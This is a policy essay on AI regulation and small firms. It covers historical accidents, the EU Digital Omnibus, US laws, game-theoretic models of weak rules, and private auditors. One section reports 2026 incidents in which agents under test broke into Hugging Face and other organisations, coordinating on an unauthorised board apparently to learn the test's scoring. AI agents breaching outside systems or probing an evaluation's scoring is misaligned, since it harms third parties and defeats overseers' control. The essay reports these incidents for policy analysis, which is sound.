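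The accident did little measurable harm. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Yet the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident changed nuclear regulation more than any other single event. So the number of victims cannot explain why some accidents change the law and others do not. Barnett and King quote research by Slovic and Weber suggesting that people may accept a train wreck that kills many, because they understand trains, but be alarmed by a small incident in a poorly understood system if it seems to be a sign of a catastrophe to come.

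The new requirements applied to every operator of a nuclear plant. The NRC stationed at least two inspectors at each plant, tightened the rules on equipment, training and staffing, and required operators to practise for emergencies several times a year. Some of the costs of these requirements rise with the number of plants a company owns. A company with one plant is at a disadvantage mainly in specialist staff, whom a larger company can share among several plants.

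The industry also began to inspect itself, forming the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", meaning that an event at any plant would affect them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged INPO a surprising success. The Nuclear Energy Institute agrees, but it is the industry's trade body and has an interest in INPO being seen as a success.

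Rees also called the industry's safety practices before the accident appalling. If he was right, the accident gave officials fairly accurate information about the other operators, and stricter rules for all of them were reasonable. The weak-firm argument assumes that the firms caught up in a new rule were mostly careful already, but many firms in the nuclear industry were not.

The President's Commission recommended that a company without demonstrated competence should not qualify for an operating licence. This would exclude weak operators rather than help them with their costs.

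### The New England Compounding Center, 2012

The New England Compounding Center in Framingham, Massachusetts, was a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes drugs to order when no standard product suits a patient. In 2012, fungus in its steroid injections caused an outbreak of meningitis and other infections. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 753 cases and 64 deaths in 20 states.

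The company was small compared with a drug manufacturer, but it did not lack money. Its bankruptcy filing showed that its owners had taken more than $16 million out of it in about a year. It already paid for sterility tests but shipped some of the injections before the results came back, so cheaper tests would have made little difference. In 2017 a federal jury convicted its president of racketeering and fraud.

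The FDA had sent the company a warning letter in 2006, but the agency's legal power over compounding pharmacies was in dispute. Congress responded to the outbreak with the Drug Quality and Security Act of November 2013. The act created a category of business called an "outsourcing facility", which may supply hospitals with sterile drugs in bulk if it follows manufacturing standards and accepts FDA inspections. Registration is voluntary, and pharmacies that only fill prescriptions for named patients remain mainly under state supervision, so the cost of the new standards fell on only part of the industry. But the act also set up a national system for tracing drugs, which applies to manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies that had nothing to do with the outbreak.

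### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

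Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that one model's malicious software package had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Neither developer was short of money. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. The incidents happened while the developers were verifying their models, and the cause was a failure to isolate the tests from the outside world, not skipped tests. Either company may have spent too little on that isolation, but competition, haste or overconfidence would explain this better than a lack of money. The argument from cost also omits the possibility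 that more testing of powerful models can increase the danger if the test environment is insecure.

The US government's main response has been a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and all the companies that signed it are large. Trump said around the same time that he would never "stifle" AI, which makes a strict federal law less likely in the near future.

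Two official inquiries could lead to stricter rules. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have prompted that investigation.

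Several other rules predate the incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, was in its final form by April and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July, eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It gave small European suppliers of loan software more time to comply in the same month that the largest developers were in the news for losing control of their agents.

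On 14 September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A government update a week earlier had listed no bill on the most capable models.

A binding law may still follow the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules in September, according to Reuters. By early October, less than three months had passed since the attack, whereas the 1938 act came about eight months after the elixir deaths and the 2013 act more than a year after the meningitis outbreak. Both drug laws also settled disputes about regulation that were years old, so having a bill that legislators can pass quickly may matter as much as the incidents do.

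Officials have so far mostly distinguished the developers of powerful models from everyone else. This is easier in AI than it was with chemical dumps, because only a few well-known companies build such models. Small deployers may still be affected through their suppliers. If a developer delays a new model, or adds safeguards and raises its prices, the twelve-person firm will have to wait or pay more, even though no new law applies to it.

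### Weak firms and powerful systems

The evidence best supports the claim that an alarming failure can lead to rules for a whole industry. This happened with drugs and nuclear power, and partly with compounding pharmacies. Customers also could not tell which firms were careful, which contributed most clearly in the elixir case. A lack of resources was a cause of the accident at Three Mile Island but not of the other two, and it does not explain the AI incidents. None of the cases shows that the cost of a new rule led other firms to skip their checks and cause the next accident.

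Weak firms could still cause many accidents that never change the law. Let *N* be the number of firms of one kind, *q* the chance that a given firm has a serious failure in a year, and *r* the chance that such a failure leads to new law. The expected number of law-changing failures a year is *N* × *q* × *r*. A lack of resources mainly raises *q*, since fewer checks let more faults through. More powerful systems mainly raise *r*, because their failures can do more harm at once or be a sign that something worse is coming.

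Suppose that 1,000 small suppliers of loan software each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a year, and that 1 in 10,000 such failures changes the law. Their failures would change the law once every hundred years on average. Five developers of powerful models, with the same 10% chance of failure but a 1 in 10 chance that a failure changes the law, would change it once every twenty years. The chance that a failure changes the law, *r*, is so low for the loan firms because wrongly refused applicants are scattered and many never learn that a tool made a mistake, whereas the elixir's victims died within weeks and doctors could name the product.

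These figures are invented, and the historical cases cannot provide real ones because historians remember them for the laws that followed. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to count serious failures that did not change the law, such as the deaths from dinitrophenol before 1937. In the available cases, however, a product's power and reach predict a change in the law better than the firm's weakness does. Massengill, for example, was a modest company by national standards, but its salesmen could distribute a poisonous product in 15 states.

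Renting powerful models could give small AI firms a similar reach. If the 1,000 loan firms replaced their tools with agents that could move money or enter other companies' systems, the chance of a failure changing the law might rise to 1 in 1,000. The loan firms would then account for one new law every ten years, twice the rate of the five developers. The money and staff that small firms have for verification would matter much more to the rest of the industry than they do now.

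## Can rules be scaled to a firm's size without leaving gaps?

Lawmakers can make a rule cheaper for small firms without leaving a gap if they reduce the work of proving compliance but keep the safety standard. Exempting small firms from the standard leaves a gap wherever a small firm can do great harm. The EU has mostly reduced the paperwork for firms that build on AI models, while New York and Illinois have written laws that bind only large developers.

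### Ways to lighten the load

Exempting firms below a size threshold saves them the most money, but it also removes a legal reason to check their AI systems. Simpler paperwork shortens the documents but keeps the duty to check. A later deadline gives a firm time to prepare, though it still has to pay for compliance. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product under a regulator's supervision and learns what the regulator expects before the product goes on sale. With free guidance, officials explain the rules once, so each firm's lawyer doesn't have to interpret them separately.

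Simpler paperwork and guidance can lead a firm to check more of its system's work, because they lower the fixed cost of checking. In the earlier invented example, halving a fixed cost of €100,000 took one firm from checking nothing to checking 75% of its work. An exemption instead leads a firm to check less, because the firm no longer expects a penalty and its priced liability falls.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

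The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, uses all of these measures except outright exemption by size. A loan tool still counts as high-risk because of what it does, and the main duties apply to suppliers of every size.

The most valuable change for the twelve-person firm may be in quality management, the largest item in CEPS's cost estimates. Under the original AI Act, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, could set up a simplified quality management system, so the firm did not qualify. The final text of the Digital Omnibus extends the option to all SMEs, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees. The saving will depend on which parts of the system officials let a small firm shorten.

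Companies that have recently outgrown the SME definition also benefit. EU law calls them small mid-caps, and ACT, a trade association that lobbied for the change, gives their limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT lists the benefits as simpler technical documentation that outside assessors must accept, a quality management system scaled to the company's size, and priority access to sandboxes. The legislators gave much the same reason as KIBV, that such firms still struggle with administration.

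Suppliers of loan tools now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, sixteen months longer than before. For AI built into products such as toys and lifts, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring a system after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which leaves suppliers of loan tools three months to use it before their deadline.

The Commission had proposed dropping the staff-training duty, but the final text keeps a weaker form of it. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that this understanding is sufficient.

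To find out whether a tool refuses one ethnic group more often than another, a tester usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data law normally forbids firms from processing. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extends it to deployers, so a lender could test the tool on its own applicants where using this data is strictly necessary.

The new EU-level sandbox will probably do little for the loan firm. It covers systems supervised by the EU's AI Office, mainly those built by the developer of the underlying model or by a company in the same group. A firm that rents its model from an unrelated provider would have to use a national sandbox. ACT notes that the entry requirements for the EU sandbox are not yet settled, and calls access "a promise, not yet a guarantee". ACT also counts wider testing in real-world conditions as a gain for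 credit-scoring tools, but according to the final text, the Act already allowed that.

### How much the changes save, and who objected

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. According to Niestadt's breakdown, €222.75 million (52%) would come from the change to staff training, and between €68 million and €204 million from the later dates. Extending the small-firm regime to small mid-caps would save those firms €2.5 million, about 0.6% of the total.

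The training figure assumed that the duty on firms would be removed entirely, so the final law should save less. The saving from later dates is temporary. The €2.5 million figure is small partly because the regime already covered SMEs and the proposal extended it only to the next group of companies. These figures count only firms' savings. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature", so it gave no comparable estimate of any harm from delaying the new checks on two groups of high-risk systems.

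The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to almost every form of relief, including the delay, the weaker training duty and the special regime for small mid-caps. Rights groups concentrated on registration. Under the original Act, if a system is meant for a use on the high-risk list but its supplier decides it is not high-risk, the supplier must register it in a public database. The Commission wanted to abolish this step. In February 2026 civil society groups asked legislators to restore it, and the EU's data protection authorities also opposed its removal. The critics feared that a supplier could otherwise exempt itself from the law without anyone outside noticing. The final text keeps the registration requirement but shortens the form.

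Small-firm associations mostly welcomed the proposal but wanted a different kind of help. SME United wanted the high-risk duties to start only once technical standards and official guidance were available. The final law instead sets the fixed dates that CCIA Europe, a computer industry association, had requested. If the standards are late again, small firms will have to interpret the law on their own, as they would have in 2026. The European Digital SME Alliance called the proposal a step forward but wanted public bodies to favour European suppliers, since simpler rules do not make small firms less dependent on foreign technology.

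ACT complains that the final law still leaves firms without templates and practical tools, and that a delay does not reduce the cost of compliance. It puts that cost at hundreds of thousands of euros per high-risk product and attributes the figure to Commission impact assessments. That is close to CEPS's estimate for a firm without a quality management system, but the Commission's own maximum was about €10,000. ACT's complaint about tools is stronger, because small firms in the Commission's consultation asked for support, guidance and simpler compliance more than for changes to the law.

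### American laws for the largest developers

New York's RAISE Act puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue over $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also applies only to large developers. The twelve-person firm doesn't train its own models, so neither law adds to its costs.

One advantage of this approach is that regulators have only a handful of companies to watch, all of which can afford the work. The thresholds also suit the danger these laws address, which comes mainly from what the most capable models can do. In the cases described earlier, a product's power and reach predicted a change in the law better than the firm's weakness did.

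A revenue threshold can still miss a dangerous developer. A start-up might raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it has much revenue. The amount of computing used in training is a better indicator of danger, but an imperfect one. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold may match an older one above it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) lists several measures that proposals have used, including computing operations (the EU AI Act), money invested (California's failed bill SB 1047), and the number of a model's parameters, which are its adjustable internal values. None of these accounts for how many people a system affects.

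Laws of this kind also don't cover ordinary uses of AI. A developer could meet every duty under New York's law while a small customer used its model to turn down creditworthy borrowers. Other laws, such as those on lending and discrimination, would have to cover that.

### When a small firm carries a large risk

A firm's headcount is a poor measure of the harm its software can do, because a firm can serve many more customers with software without adding many staff. The twelve-person firm could sign up one large bank and go from 20,000 applications a year to two million without hiring anyone. A company with 5,000 employees might use AI only to sort its own invoices.

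In the earlier example, the firm's unchecked tool did €2 million of harm a year, and checks costing about €184,000 would have covered 97.5% of the work. Exempting the firm because it has few employees would save it the €184,000 but leave the public with about €1.95 million of avoidable harm. If the tool handled only 400 applications a year, the harm would be €40,000, too little to justify any checking. An exemption would then make sense for a firm of any size, because so few people use the tool.

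Lawmakers could therefore base a threshold on how many people a system makes decisions about, perhaps combined with how serious those decisions are. The EU already accounts for seriousness by classifying systems according to their use. Counting people is difficult because a supplier may not know how many applicants each lender screens, and the number can change within weeks. Employee numbers and turnover are easier to verify, which helps to explain why laws use them.

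Lighter treatment can also weaken a firm's incentive to check its systems, even when the duty to check remains. Under the small-firm regime, authorities give small firms special consideration when setting penalties, and the proposal extended this to small mid-caps. A smaller fine is easier for a small company to survive, but it also reduces what the company expects to lose from a fault. The reduction may have little effect on a judgment-proof firm, which couldn't pay the larger fine in full anyway.

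### Arranging a business around a rule

A threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. Suppose a small mid-cap would pay an extra €400,000 a year in compliance costs once its sales passed €150 million, and that it earns 5 cents of profit on each additional euro of sales. It would need €8 million of extra sales to break even. A firm with sales of €149 million might then turn away a customer who would bring in €5 million of sales.

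The Omnibus moved this step to firms that can better bear it. An extra €400,000 is 0.8% of turnover for a firm at the SME definition's €50 million limit, but less than 0.3% for a firm with a turnover of €150 million. The change should help mid-sized firms, which Trebbi and colleagues found carry the heaviest burden in the United States.

An owner cannot get round the rule simply by splitting one firm into two, because the EU definition counts the staff and turnover of linked companies together. Moving abroad does not help either, because Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are established.

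The Omnibus narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether some AI inside a regulated product is high-risk. The test is now whether the system's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety. Software that exists only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify. The distinction is sensible, but it gives a manufacturer a reason to describe a borderline function as a matter of efficiency.

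Firms can also avoid the new duties by launching early. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant cut-off date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties, unless it significantly changes the design. The twelve-person firm could launch its tool just before the deadline and then sell it to new lenders for years.

The provision protects firms from having to recall products that were legal when they built them, which is reasonable for a lift or a toy. It fits AI software less well, because the supplier would have a reason not to fix a known weakness if the fix meant redesigning the tool. A firm that rents its model may be unable to keep the design unchanged, since the provider can withdraw the old version. The final text's explanation of the rule does not cover whether replacing the model counts as a significant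 change.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

A rule can also fail when everyone obeys it. Laufer and colleagues, whose paper also appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, show that a product can become less safe in this case. Their model has a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI, and a "specialist", which adapts it for one market, as the loan firm does.

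In the simplest version, the only thing the two firms choose is safety. The regulator first announces any minimum. The developer then brings the product to a safety level *a*, at a cost of *a*². The specialist sees this and raises the product to a final level *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Each further step in safety costs a firm more than the one before. The finished product earns revenue equal to *b*, which the firms share. With an equal split and all amounts in millions of euros, their profits are

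developer: *b*/2 − *a*²

specialist: *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without a rule, the specialist stops after adding 0.25 of safety, because one more step would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer can predict this and knows that whatever it contributes will carry through to the final product, so it weighs cost against revenue in the same way and also contributes 0.25. The product's safety reaches 0.50, and each firm earns €187,500.

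Suppose the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.40 and makes only the specialist responsible. The product then falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because the developer can contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the requirement. Starting from zero, the specialist would prefer to stop at 0.25, but the law requires 0.40, and it still earns €40,000 at that level, which is better than leaving the market. The developer's revenue falls from €250,000 to €200,000, but it no longer spends €62,500 on safety, so its profit rises.

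The table compares this rule with others. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows themselves, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Minimum required | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | €187,500 | €187,500 |
| 0.40, specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | €200,000 | €40,000 |
| 0.60, specialist only | 0.05 | 0.60 | €297,000 | €0 |
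| 0.40, developer only | 0.40 | 0.65 | €165,000 | €262,500 |
| 0.10 for the developer, 0.45 for the final product | 0.10 | 0.45 | €215,000 | €102,500 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 1.00 | €250,000 | €250,000 |

With these numbers, a minimum on the specialist alone reduces safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by contributing nothing. A minimum above 0.50 makes the product safer, but the specialist pays for nearly all of it. At 0.60, the developer contributes just enough to stop the specialist from leaving the market, and the specialist makes no profit. A rule that puts all the responsibility on the firm closest to the customer can therefore leave that firm under-resourced, which is the situation regulators worry about.

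In the last row, high minimums for both firms double the product's safety and raise both profits. The firms could not reach this result through promises alone. If the developer contributed 0.50 and trusted the specialist to do the same, the specialist would add only 0.25 and earn €312,500, while the developer's profit would fall to €125,000. The developer expects this, so it contributes less. A binding minimum assures each firm that the other will contribute its share.

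Regulating both firms is not enough if the minimums are too low, as the row with 0.10 and 0.45 shows. In the model, a minimum on the developer alone never reduces safety. In the example, it also helps the specialist, which starts from a safer product.

The result does not depend on the firms splitting revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms could agree how to share revenue after learning of the rule, and some weak rules still backfired. They also studied a fuller version in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety. For the type of cost they assume, they prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever both firms would have invested in safety and performance without regulation.

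### Do safer products earn more?

The model assumes that every improvement in safety brings in more revenue. If the market pays nothing for safety, neither firm invests in it without a rule, so a required minimum cannot make things worse. But neither firm gains from the rule either, because it only adds to their costs.

Between these extremes, the effects shrink as the reward for safety falls. If customers paid a fifth as much for safety, the unregulated product's safety would be only 0.10 instead of 0.50. A minimum on the specialist would backfire only between 0.075 and 0.10. The minimums that maximise the firms' joint profit would be 0.10 for the developer and 0.20 for the final product, but the public might need much more safety than these minimums require.

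Evidence from the car industry is mixed. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recalls that Ford advertised seat belts as a $9 option in 1956 and gained no competitive edge. The industry's prevailing view was that safety doesn't sell. In 1959 Volvo let competitors use its three-point belt, a decision Arbel argues was neither short-sighted nor reckless. One advertising campaign can't settle whether safety sells, but Ford's suggests that customers don't automatically reward it, even when they can see the belt and are themselves at risk.

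A weak rule on the loan tool's accuracy could backfire. Lenders will pay for better predictions of default, so suppliers already work on accuracy voluntarily, and they could cut that work back to what the rule requires. Lenders will pay little to prevent wrongful refusals, so suppliers do little voluntary work on them that they could cut. A rule against wrongful refusals is therefore unlikely to backfire, but suppliers would have little reason to welcome it.

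The model also has only one developer, while real developers compete, and a developer that neglected safety might lose customers to a rival. Many of a developer's customers are in other countries or unregulated uses, so it would not redesign its AI model just because the EU regulates loan software. On the other hand, the model lets the specialist make up for anything the developer neglects. The loan firm cannot repair a fault in training data it has never seen, so a developer's neglect could do more damage than it does in the formulas. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law.

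The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models as well as the specialist, under rules that have applied since August 2025. ACT regrets that the Omnibus did not ease those rules for ACT members that build on or with such models. But strict duties on the developer may benefit a firm that only rents a model, as they do in the table.

Under the model, shorter forms are a good kind of relief because they lower the specialist's costs without changing the minimum. Lowering the minimum for small specialists is riskier because it could bring the minimum into the range where the developer does less.

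### Dividing the checks between the loan firm and its supplier

Developers and the firms they supply can each do checks that the other cannot. Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer decides on training, general tests, safeguards and documentation, while the medical software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The developer cannot foresee every clinical use, and the software company would struggle to find weaknesses in the model it received.

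The loan firm's supplier could do some checks once for all its customers. It could test whether hidden instructions in an applicant's documents can change the model's answer, how much answers vary when the input stays the same, and how well the model reads payslips in different languages. It could also record what changed in each new version. If these tests cost €100,000 and the supplier has 1,000 customers, each customer's share is €100. If every customer repeated the tests, they would spend €100 million in total, and most would have less access to the model than the supplier.

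The twelve-person firm has to do the checks that depend on its own product. Only it can test how its scoring rules combine with the model, because the supplier has never seen those rules. It needs to compare the tool's recommendations with past loans, look separately at groups such as seasonal workers, and repeat a shorter version of these tests when the model or the rules change. The lender has to supply the results of its loans and make sure its staff read applications before they accept a recommendation.

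Some checks need both the supplier and the firm using its model. The supplier's tests may show that a new version reads bank statements more accurately, but the loan firm still has to check whether its old cut-off for refusing applicants is right. It can do this before any applicant is affected if the supplier gives customers a few weeks with the new version before withdrawing the old one. The Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to tell firms that build on those models what they can do and where they are weak.

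Dividing the work also risks each firm assuming that the other has done a check. The supplier may also keep a known fault to itself, as the reactor's supplier did before the accident at Three Mile Island. A large customer can require fault reports in its contract, but the twelve-person firm usually has to accept standard terms. A law requiring suppliers to report known faults to every customer would give the small firm the same warning, and would cost the supplier little once it had found the fault.

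## Can auditors, insurers and liability spread the cost?

Auditors, insurers and public testing services can spread the cost of verification across many firms, but only for work that the firms would otherwise duplicate. These third parties also need a reason to do the work well, but an auditor that depends on its clients for income has a reason to go easy on them. Making rivals pay for one another's disasters might lead a few large developers to monitor each other, but it would not lead a thousand small deployers to do so.

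### Turning a fixed cost into a fee

A specialist can interpret a law or design a test suite once and charge each client a share of the cost. Suppose a firm working alone would pay a fixed cost *F*, and a fraction *c* of that work is common to all *n* of the specialist's clients. Before any profit, each client's fee is

*cF*/*n* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

In the first invented example, the twelve-person firm spent $200,000 a year on fixed checks, or $10 for each of its 20,000 loan applications. If a specialist serves 50 such firms and 90% of the work is common to all of them, each pays $23,600, or $1.18 per application. If only 20% is common, each pays $160,800, or $8.04 per application. In that case, adding another 50 clients would save each firm only $400, because the specialist still has to do $160,000 of separate work for each one.

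Firms can mostly share legal advice, templates for written procedures and tests of a rented model. When the provider updates the model, the specialist can retest it once on behalf of all the clients that rent it. But the specialist has to test each firm's scoring rules separately, and each lender's applicants are different. Sharing is also risky, because a fault that the specialist's tests miss goes unnoticed at all 50 firms.

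Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, recommend "compliance as a service", in which a specialist handles different countries' rules for many start-ups. In their simulation, tripling fixed compliance costs from $200,000 to $600,000 turns a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss for a start-up with $2 million in revenue. The same increase lowers the margin of a "tech giant" with just $20 million in revenue from 22% to 20%, so even a modest difference in size can decide whether a firm survives a new fixed cost.

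Wu and Liu's projects at PerceptIn, the self-driving vehicle company they run, show how much of the work can be specific to one place. Before a trial in a European city, PerceptIn had to explain how its vehicles would handle 40 different situations. It had budgeted 20 working days and $10,000, but spent 400 days and $200,000, because each answer led to more questions. A specialist with experience of other cities might have predicted some of the questions, but could not have reused answers about another company's vehicles on different streets. In China, by contrast, PerceptIn paid $25,000 a month for a test site, which several companies could have shared.

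Wu and Liu put the average cost of compliance at $344,000 per project, 2.3 times the cost of research and development. They define compliance broadly, counting a $500,000 promotional effort in Japan because it helped win officials' trust. Self-driving vehicles also need physical tests that loan software does not.

### Private regulators under state licence

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) goes further and proposes turning the specialist into a regulator. The government would set the results AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate of wrongful loan refusals. Companies would have to buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice, which the government would license and supervise. Clark and Hadfield argue that governments lack the money and speed to regulate AI well themselves, while competing private regulators would have a reason to invent better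 and cheaper methods.

AI companies choose which regulator to pay. Suppose a strict regulator rejects 30% of loan tools and a lenient one rejects 5%, and each rejection costs the supplier €500,000 in repairs and delay. The supplier would lose an average of €150,000 per tool with the strict regulator and €25,000 with the lenient one. To attract the supplier, the strict regulator would have to charge €125,000 less per tool, even though it probably does more work. It could keep its clients by relaxing its tests, but the lenient regulator could then relax its own further, leading to a race to the bottom among regulators instead of AI companies.

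The government can stop this race only if it notices which regulators are lenient and withdraws their licences. Clark and Hadfield discuss the danger that companies will capture their regulators or collude with them. They draw warnings from the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They find more hopeful lessons in private certifiers of medical devices and the United Kingdom's approved regulators of legal services.

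### How to pay a private regulator

Paying private regulators a bonus for each violation they catch can fail to keep them strict, as *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows. In its model, a regulator can invest in good detection at a cost of 1, or invest nothing and catch nobody. AI companies see what the regulator has done before they decide whether to develop safely. Some companies therefore behave safely only when the regulator could catch them, so it earns no bonus from them.

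Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. The table uses their main example, in which the payment is 1.2 and a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of detecting unsafe behaviour. Each cell gives the profit of a regulator that invests, then the profit of one that does not.

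| Companies' behaviour | Bounty | Vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 and 0 | 0.2 and 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 and 0 | −0.57 and 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 and 0 | 0.2 and 0 |

The bottom row shows why the bounty fails. A regulator that invests deters every company from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty however large, and loses what it invested. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its payment because it let nothing unsafe through, and any payment above 1 makes the investment worthwhile.

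The vigilant incentive has weaknesses too. When companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by not investing, so regulators may grow complacent and unsafe companies may return. When companies are always unsafe, even a regulator that invests misses so many that it often loses its payment. By the model's formulas, regulators would then invest only if the payment exceeded about 2.8. Bova and colleagues warn that payments that large would also make regulators strict where the risk is low, which would hold back harmless products.

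The government must also find out what the regulators missed, which it always does in the model. If it found only a quarter of the misses, the payment would, by the model's logic, have to be above 4 instead of above 1. That is a serious problem for loan software, where a wrongful refusal can stay hidden for years. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own, which reduces the savings from handing the work to private regulators.

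The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it does not test whether they would pick the most lenient one. A government could assign regulators too, perhaps by lot. That would prevent companies from choosing a lenient regulator, but regulators would have much less reason to compete on price and quality.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors that adopt parts of this idea. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

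SB 813 leaves out two requirements that Clark and Hadfield's plan depends on: the government must set the results, and companies must buy oversight. An earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final text, auditors propose their own measures and methods when they apply, and no company has to hire one. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

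The company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rule stops a company from openly buying a pass. A disappointed client can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, so an auditor that fears losing the client has a reason to be lenient. The agency can guard against this by suspending auditors, and its suspension procedures must take account of conflicts of interest and failures to follow proper standards.

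Lawmakers also reduced what a company can gain from an audit. Under earlier drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final text, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the injured person's lawsuit. The presumption would have increased demand for lenient audits as much as strict ones. Now the injured person's lawyer can attack a weak audit in court, so a thorough audit should be worth more to the company that paid for it. The twelve-person firm has little to gain from an audit under either version, because applicants who never learn they were mistakenly refused do not sue.

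One clause requires the agency, as far as practicable, to let auditors reuse reports they prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. A small firm that already pays for an audit under another law might then avoid paying for most of a second one.

The other law, AB 1405, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), regulates auditors directly. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with California law must first join a public register. Auditors must tell clients what they did not assess, keep their records for ten years, and have no interests that would impair their judgement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

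Auditors will probably pass the cost of registration on to their clients. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees from 100 auditors covered the whole estimate, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. An auditor with 100 clients would need to add $500 to $1,000 to each bill, and one with five clients $10,000 to $20,000. Fixed costs would thus burden small auditors as they do small AI firms, and might leave clients with fewer auditors to choose from.

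AB 1405 also forbids auditors to evaluate their own work. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls acting as both auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest, so the ban is sensible. But it reduces how much firms save by using compliance services. If the twelve-person firm buys its written procedures from one company, it needs another to audit them, and the auditor has to learn about the product from scratch.

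Independence rules can also exclude people with rare skills. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Where a long period would rule out too many experts, they suggest that recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. It keeps a 12-month wait for people moving from a client to an auditor if they had a significant role in what they would be auditing.

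### When does insurance reward safety?

An insurer takes on part of a firm's possible losses in return for a premium. The firm then has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, although he states that it did not fund the research.

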